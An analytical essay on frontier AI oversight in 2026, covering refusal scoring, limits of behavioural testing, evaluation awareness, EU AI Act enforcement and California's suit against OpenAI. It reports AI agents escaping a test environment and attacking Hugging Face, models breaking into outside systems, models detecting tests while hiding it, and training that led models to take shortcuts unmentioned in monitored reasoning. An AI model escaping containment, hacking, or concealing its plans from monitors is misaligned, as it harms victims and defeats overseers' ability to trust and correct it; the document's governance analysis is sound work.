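The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI went on to test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The interruption was short, but it required no change in British law because AISI had no legal right to the models. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. A British mandate could make testing a condition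 of selling a model in Britain, but it could not compel a company to hand over a model that it sells only elsewhere or that its own government forbids it to share.

Days after the news about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) reports this commitment and a proposal from Hungary to put EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Unlike an evaluator who can only query a model, an embedded evaluator could ask engineers how they built a test, watch a model before anyone schedules its release, and notice when a safety review starts after the launch date is fixed.

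However, evaluators who work closely with a developer can lose their independence. US bank regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the bankers. Under Amodei's commitment, the developer admits the evaluators and can presumably remove them. Under Hungary's idea, a public body would employ them, which protects their jobs better but requires access to offices that are mostly in California. After the events of September, it seems far from certain that the US would consent to that access. The AI Act already lets the AI Office evaluate models itself, without a permanent team on site.

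### A judgement inside a score

Evaluators with full access to a model still have to use judgement. OpenAI, for example, had to decide how to score GPT-6 Astra's refusals in a test of dangerous capabilities. A refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. Martino Lena points to a passage in the model's system card where OpenAI counts refusals as successes, as if the model could have completed every task it declined.

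The choice matters most when refusals are common. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 25 and refuses 35:

- counting refusals as failures gives 40 / 100 = 40%;
- leaving them out gives 40 / 65 = 62%;
- counting them as successes gives 75 / 100 = 75%.

If the developer's danger threshold is 70%, only the last method puts the model over it. OpenAI's method avoids missing a capability the model has, at the risk of crediting it with skills it lacks. Overestimating the model is the better mistake in a safety test, because a thief or jailbreaker may get past the refusals. But if a developer trains a new version to refuse more, that version's capability score rises even if its skills stay the same, so scores from different versions are hard to compare. The method also doesn't catch a model that deliberately underperforms. Testing a version without trained refusals removes most of the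 ambiguity, which is one reason evaluators ask for it.

Martino Lena objects that nothing in the card distinguishes OpenAI's choice from a technical necessity, not to the choice itself. According to the same card, the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and OpenAI released the model anyway, relying on its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. No measurement could settle whether releasing it on that basis was acceptable.

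She proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements occur, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Developers would enter each decision, and the principles behind it, under the matching heading. The Office would not tell them what to decide, but it could compare companies and, if one always made the more lenient choice, ask why. The current Code of Practice calls for some justifications but leaves companies to define much of what needs one.

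A list like this would take little work to produce, and it would help outsiders find the choices. But companies could fill it with stock phrases, as they do with accounts of framework revisions. For choices about scoring, a stronger remedy is to publish the number of successes, failures and refusals separately. Readers could then calculate all three percentages without having to trust anyone's reasons for preferring one.

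### The argument that behavioural tests cannot carry the weight

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws now rely on claims that no amount of behavioural testing can establish, even when the tests are well scored. These are claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive strategically. Tests cannot establish them because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that has none. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are good evidence of bias, robustness or the presence of a skill, such as when a model shows it can write a working exploit by doing so.

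A little arithmetic shows the force of this. Suppose evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes. If the test catches 90% of models with hidden objectives, a pass lowers the probability to

0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.5%

If models with hidden objectives are good at concealing them and the test catches only 10%, the result after a pass is

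0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95) = 4.5%

The evaluators have learned almost nothing from the second test. Worse, they usually don't know which test they have, because measuring the catch rate requires a supply of models known to have hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a law's evidence requires and the access that independent verifiers have. They rank access in five levels: queries, documents, partial access to a model's internals, full access, and evaluators embedded by the state. Among 21 laws and policies, they rate Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme best because ordinary tests can check most of its claims. The AI Act's Article 55 has a gap that better access could close. They rate California's SB 53 worst because checking its claims about catastrophic risk requires access that no independent verifier routinely has.

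Seth and Sankarapu's reading of the laws is the weakest part of their argument. They checked only four of the 21 laws against the primary legal text. SB 53's duties on catastrophic risk do not include proving that a model has no hidden objective. The paper does distinguish what is legally sufficient from what an outsider can verify, but the word "demands" in its title blurs the two. It also says that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of the vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 has civil penalties too. The narrower point holds despite these errors. If a company reports that its tests found no sign of deception, officials and journalists may take this to mean that the model does not deceive.

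Their remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. In a voluntary pilot, a developer would make a specific claim, for instance that a model reliably refuses to help with bioweapons, and support it in three ways:

- a probe that predicts from the model's activations when a request falls under the claim;
- an experiment that disables particular components and shows that the refusals then drop;
- a comparison showing that the internal pattern appeared during safety training and not before.

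An independent verifier would repeat each step on secure hardware with a fixed computing budget and apply minimum scores that the developer could not lower. It would publish the verdict even if the repetition failed.

Some evidence suggests that internal access helps. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite a contest in which researchers tried to discover an objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and a fourth without that access did not. The successful teams benefited partly from reading the training data, so interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) explains only part of their success.

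A probe built from known examples of deception may miss a kind researchers have never seen. The pilot's methods also currently work only on models of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Seth and Sankarapu call the full version "aspirational" above 405 billion. Their strongest self-criticism is that unreliable internal evidence could make weak claims look scientific. They answer that three independent lines of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that if the pilot fails, legislators should ask companies for more modest claims.

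### Models that suspect a test

The argument requires only that a model act differently when it thinks it is being tested, not that it be scheming. Models now suspect they are being tested very often. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

To see what this does to a clean result, suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and observe no serious misbehaviour. When there are no failures in n independent tests, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

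1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 tests, this limit is 0.3%. If the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, only the other 40 measure how it behaves without that suspicion, and the limit for 40 tests is 7.2%. Even 7.2% may be too low, since those 40 tests could be unusually simple.

Reading the model's reasoning reveals only some of the cases in which it recognises a test. In AISI's tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

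Anthropic also looks for test awareness in a model's internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, it found signs of awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure is narrower than AISI's 96%, which covers any consideration of the possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for reporting how common awareness is but hardly estimating what it changes. The 43% would be unimportant if awareness only made the model slightly more polite, but the rest of the alignment results would be close to worthless if it turned sabotage into good conduct.

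One good reply to this pessimism is that awareness of being tested weakens only favourable results. If a model behaves badly while it believes someone is watching, that is strong evidence against it. One objection is that the model may have thought the victims were imaginary, as Mythos 5 often reasoned in AISI's hacking exercise. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's justifications were invalid, and that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

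Another reply is that a model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the results only if the model is less suspicious in real use. A model that also suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary work would behave much the same in both settings. Anthropic's constitution aims at this consistency by asking Claude to act as though the consequences may be real. But the July incident shows that a model that mistakes the real world for a test may become reckless instead of careful.

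The best way to deal with models recognising tests is to measure the effect directly. Researchers can find the internal activity that represents "this is a test", suppress it, and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour rose in some tests, which shows that awareness had made the earlier results look better and that researchers could detect this. Suppression may disturb other parts of the model, so the new figure is also an estimate. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals for this work, and notes that Anthropic used the technique on Mythos Preview. Evaluators who can only query the model cannot repeat the experiment and have to accept the developer's figure.

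This kind of access could also settle a dispute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their reruns of the July exercise, but disagree about whether newer models did better because training had improved them or because they had noticed the test. If suppressing the newer models' awareness of being tested left their behaviour unchanged, the case that training had improved them would be much stronger.

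Seth and Sankarapu are right that a clean behavioural record cannot certify the absence of a hidden objective, so it is a mistake to use behavioural tests to prove that a model is safe. The tests are still useful in law because they can prove that a company's model is dangerous, which is often all a regulator needs to act.

### What happened when New York City required audits

Most of these arrangements are too new to judge, but since July 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent audits of software that scores or ranks job applicants and candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

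The audit centres on the impact ratio, which for a group of applicants is

the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. American regulators have used 0.8 as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination since 1978. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 complies with the law but may well face a discrimination suit.

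In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues examined compliance by having 155 students search for the documents of 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants for 13 (3.3%). The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and it doesn't have to tell anyone if it decides the tool is exempt. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, which is what the study's title refers to.

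Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a strong incentive to stop using the tool, reinterpret its role or keep quiet, so published audits are a poor sample of the tools in use. The impact ratio is also a narrow measure, covering sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.

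Enforcement did little to correct this. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer agency had received only two complaints in about two years. Most applicants do not know that software rejected them, so an agency that relies on complaints will receive few. When the agency reviewed 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. About three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right agency.

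Mandatory audits of frontier models would avoid some of these failures. Few companies train such models and a regulator can identify them, so a missing report would be obvious. A compute threshold also leaves companies less room to exempt themselves than New York's test, which depends on how much weight a recruiter gave to a score. The auditor's independence would be a bigger difficulty, because developers would choose and pay their auditors, as New York's employers or their software suppliers do, unless a statute gave that choice to someone else. New York required auditors to calculate one agreed number, the impact ratio, and still got it from fewer than one employer in twenty. Frontier auditors would have a harder task because there is no equivalent measure for deception.

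## Investigations, penalties and public lawsuits

Outside evaluators usually see only what a developer agrees to show them. Governments can compel a company to hand over records, and the EU can also demand access to the model itself. Officials began using these powers on frontier developers after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in summer 2026.

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their research environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The Next Web reported at the time that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but METR found in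 August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Claude models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests.

### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office handles most of this enforcement.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
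|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | None beyond relevance to the provider's duties |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so | The documents are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Request compliance or steps to reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
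| Market restriction (Article 93) | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to reply |

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the AI Office may first try a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If a case is urgent and there is preliminary evidence of an infringement, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

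The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of turnover is more than €15 million for larger providers. A provider with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Providers that give misleading or incomplete answers to an information request face the same maximum fine as those that breach the safety duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission must take a provider's commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the fine.

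The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the details of the evaluation power. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code, the systems that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's queries.

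The powers to keep test questions secret from the developer and to change the model's internal state address two weaknesses of outside evaluation. The developer can't train its model on questions it can't see, and the evaluator can repeat a test with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed.

Staffing limits the Commission more than its legal authority does, since the unit that evaluates models reportedly has 36 staff. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but when judging their independence it must consider any contracts they had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution against conflicts of interest, but many people who have tested frontier models did so under an agreement with a developer, so a strict reading would leave few experts to choose from.

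### Requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices"). On security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

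OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and demanded more. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the demand on 9 October. A Commission spokesperson said the questions concern how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

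In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

Counting incidents is a useful first step because the Commission's scientific advisers worry that many go unreported, but the Commission depends on the companies for the count. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, researchers and civil society groups point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations and to follow up with evaluations, fines and market removal if necessary.

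### Does the Act cover a test that escapes?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. Its preamble, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, gives innovation and scientific freedom as the reasons. Both companies had their incidents during tests, so the exemption may protect them.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act plainly doesn't apply to testing and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one put into service. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). The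 Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for ending the research exemption when a test harms someone in Europe, but weak evidence that the Act already does so. The provider's duties begin when it sells or supplies a model, and nothing in the exemption's text ends it when a test causes such harm. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", but that phrase describes a temporary trial that someone deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and nobody planned to test a model on Hugging Face.

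A narrower argument seems stronger. The exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. The Next Web identified one of the two models in the break-in as Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it had a continuing duty to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and the break-in is evidence of how well it did so. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. But California describes the models as experimental versions, so the Commission would have to show that the tested version was still legally the same model as the Sol on sale.

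Timing is another difficulty because the break-in took place in July, before the Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist when the conduct occurred. A case about poor monitoring that continued after 2 August would avoid this problem. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for continuing conduct that period starts when the conduct ends (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

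### Asking why models are harder to monitor

Developers monitor agents partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If an agent writes that it will edit a failing test instead of fixing the program, an automated monitor can flag the plan. The Commission's question about monitoring therefore also concerns how developers train models, because training can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

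Google gave an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts, so the 61% drop could be mistaken for better behaviour.

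A regulator could start by asking whether any reward or penalty depended on the reasoning text, at which stage of training, and for how long. The Act already requires providers to document their training methods and what their models are designed to optimise for. But Google's penalty was accidental, so a developer might honestly deny having one and be wrong. The regulator would therefore need to see the code that calculated the rewards as well as the company's description of it.

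The regulator could also measure the effect. It would need saved versions of the model from before and after the training stage, and tasks on which a program can detect a shortcut without reading the reasoning. For each version, it would calculate

hidden share = shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning / all detected shortcuts

A sample of 100 shortcuts from each version would be enough to distinguish 11.2% from 36.4%. The implementing regulation doesn't mention earlier versions, but it allows the Commission to request any access that the provider's employees have. The provider would also need to have kept the earlier versions.

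A rise in the hidden share wouldn't prove that a penalty caused it, because other changes in the same training stage could make a model write less about its plans. To find out, someone would have to repeat the training without the penalty, which could be very expensive for a large model. Regulators also have to be careful not to judge models by how rarely their reasoning mentions misbehaviour, because that would give developers a reason to do deliberately what Google did by accident.

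### California's complaint against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In a case over misleading statements, the state must show that they were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone lost money by relying on them. The other law lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of many people.

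The claim about misleading statements compares what OpenAI told the public with how it ran its tests.

| OpenAI's assurances, according to California | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| Experiments took place under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack |
| Test environments were secure enough to contain the models | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment |
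| OpenAI used robust monitoring and appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI removed safeguards for experiments and did not follow its own policies |

One of those policies is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework. Headwaters Wire reports that California accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that the framework called for. This accusation is probably the strongest part of the claim if the promise is as specific as that report suggests. Courts often dismiss vague assurances, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously, as sales talk, but a judge can check a promise of continuous monitoring against the company's logs.

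California also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or what it counted as losing control. Some cases may have been minor, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more cases. But even a few serious ones would matter to the deception claim if OpenAI knew about them while assuring the public that it had constant oversight.

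OpenAI and the state also disagree about records. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this alleged obstruction as central to the case. The state wants details of every incident OpenAI knows about, and a court could order the company to provide more during the case.

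Johnson asked OpenAI for comment but published no reply. A legal nonprofit separately sued OpenAI over the same break-in under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny. Bonta's allegations are also unproven.

### What the state could win

California seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge treated the 80 losses of control as the violations, two defendants would pay

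80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the judge instead counted one violation for each customer who received a misleading statement, and there were 100,000 such customers, the total would be $500 million. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. Items such as individual brochures were counted as separate violations.

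The state also wants OpenAI to surrender money it gained from the alleged violations, and it is seeking an injunction, a court order requiring the company to change its conduct. The injunction could matter most for alignment procedures, because a judge could order OpenAI to monitor every test of a dangerous model, have outsiders check the containment first, or keep certain safeguards on. OpenAI would face penalties for contempt if it did not comply.

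The nuisance claim could support similar orders, but it is less certain to succeed. California courts held lead paint manufacturers liable for a nuisance because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid maker in 2021, partly because it did not want to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's tests resemble an older kind of nuisance, in which a factory lets something harmful escape onto its neighbours' land. The state will still have to show that the tests threaten many people, not only the few organisations that agents have attacked.

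### Why California used general law

The complaint's caption lists only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law. It omits SB 53, which seems like the natural basis for a suit about broken safety promises because it penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks.

One likely reason is that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, while general consumer law has no such limit. Another likely reason is that SB 53 provides for civil penalties but not injunctions. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a violation of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

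When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company agreed to binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). A breach of those commitments would be easier to argue than a nuisance, but they would protect the public only as far as their terms go.

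Other authorities are using general law too. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection and nuisance laws over harms to ChatGPT users. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. General law lets officials act on harms that legislators haven't anticipated, but developers can't easily predict which monitoring a court will consider adequate.

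### Whistleblowers and complaints

Investigators often need someone to tell them what to ask for. For example, an engineer may know that a team switched off monitoring that the company still promises in its public documents. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, a public complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model. If a downstream provider's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the provider's views before closing the case.

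Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. An employer that dismisses such a person has to prove it had another reason. However, the directive works through the laws of EU member states, and most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could report through the AI Office's channel but would probably have to rely on American law for protection.

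SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Its special protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees are covered by California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Bonta's suit could widen that protection in practice. If breaking a published safety promise can be an unfair business practice, an employee who reports a broken promise to the state is reporting a suspected violation.

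Complaints from victims also matter, since OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. A victim may see only unusual traffic and not know which company's agent caused it, so a complaint tool works best when developers also keep logs that let someone trace an attack.

### Keeping promises or making fewer

Suing companies over published promises could make them keep those promises, or it could make them promise less. Suppose a promise to monitor every test is worth B to a company in customers and goodwill, and costs K to keep. Breaking it carries an expected penalty P, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the cost. The company can choose between

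- keeping the promise, worth B − K;
- breaking it, worth B − P;
- saying nothing, worth 0.

Suppose B is $10 million and K, the cost of monitoring, is $6 million. If P is only $2 million, the company does best by breaking the promise. If lawsuits raise P to $20 million, it does best by keeping it. But if monitoring costs $15 million, the same increase in P makes the company withdraw the promise, which is more honest but doesn't lead to any more monitoring.

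SB 53 and the Code of Practice partly prevent that outcome, because developers can't stay silent on topics a framework must cover. But developers can still replace a specific promise with a vague one. In Zhu's study of safety frameworks, most material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Those changes came before Bonta's suit, but they suggest that developers would find it easy to respond this way.

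There is little direct evidence from AI companies. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. By then Bonta had opened his investigation, but the pause could equally have been a response to the incidents. The suit is only weeks old, and nobody has compared developers' promises before and after it. The companies' answers to the Commission about how they changed their practices would be better evidence, but they are not public.

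Research on shareholder lawsuits gives some support to the worry that companies will make fewer promises. In 1995 the US Congress made it harder to sue companies over forecasts that turned out wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that technology firms then issued more forecasts, especially firms at high risk of being sued. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies disclosed less after shareholders had sued them. But lawsuits should discourage promises about a company's own conduct less than they discourage forecasts, because a company controls whether it monitors its tests but not whether its sales rise.

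Regulators can also give developers some reason to make commitments. The Commission must consider a provider's commitments under the code of practice when it sets a fine. Under Article 93, it can also accept commitments from a provider and make them binding. A developer can change its own framework at any time, but if it breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen the case.
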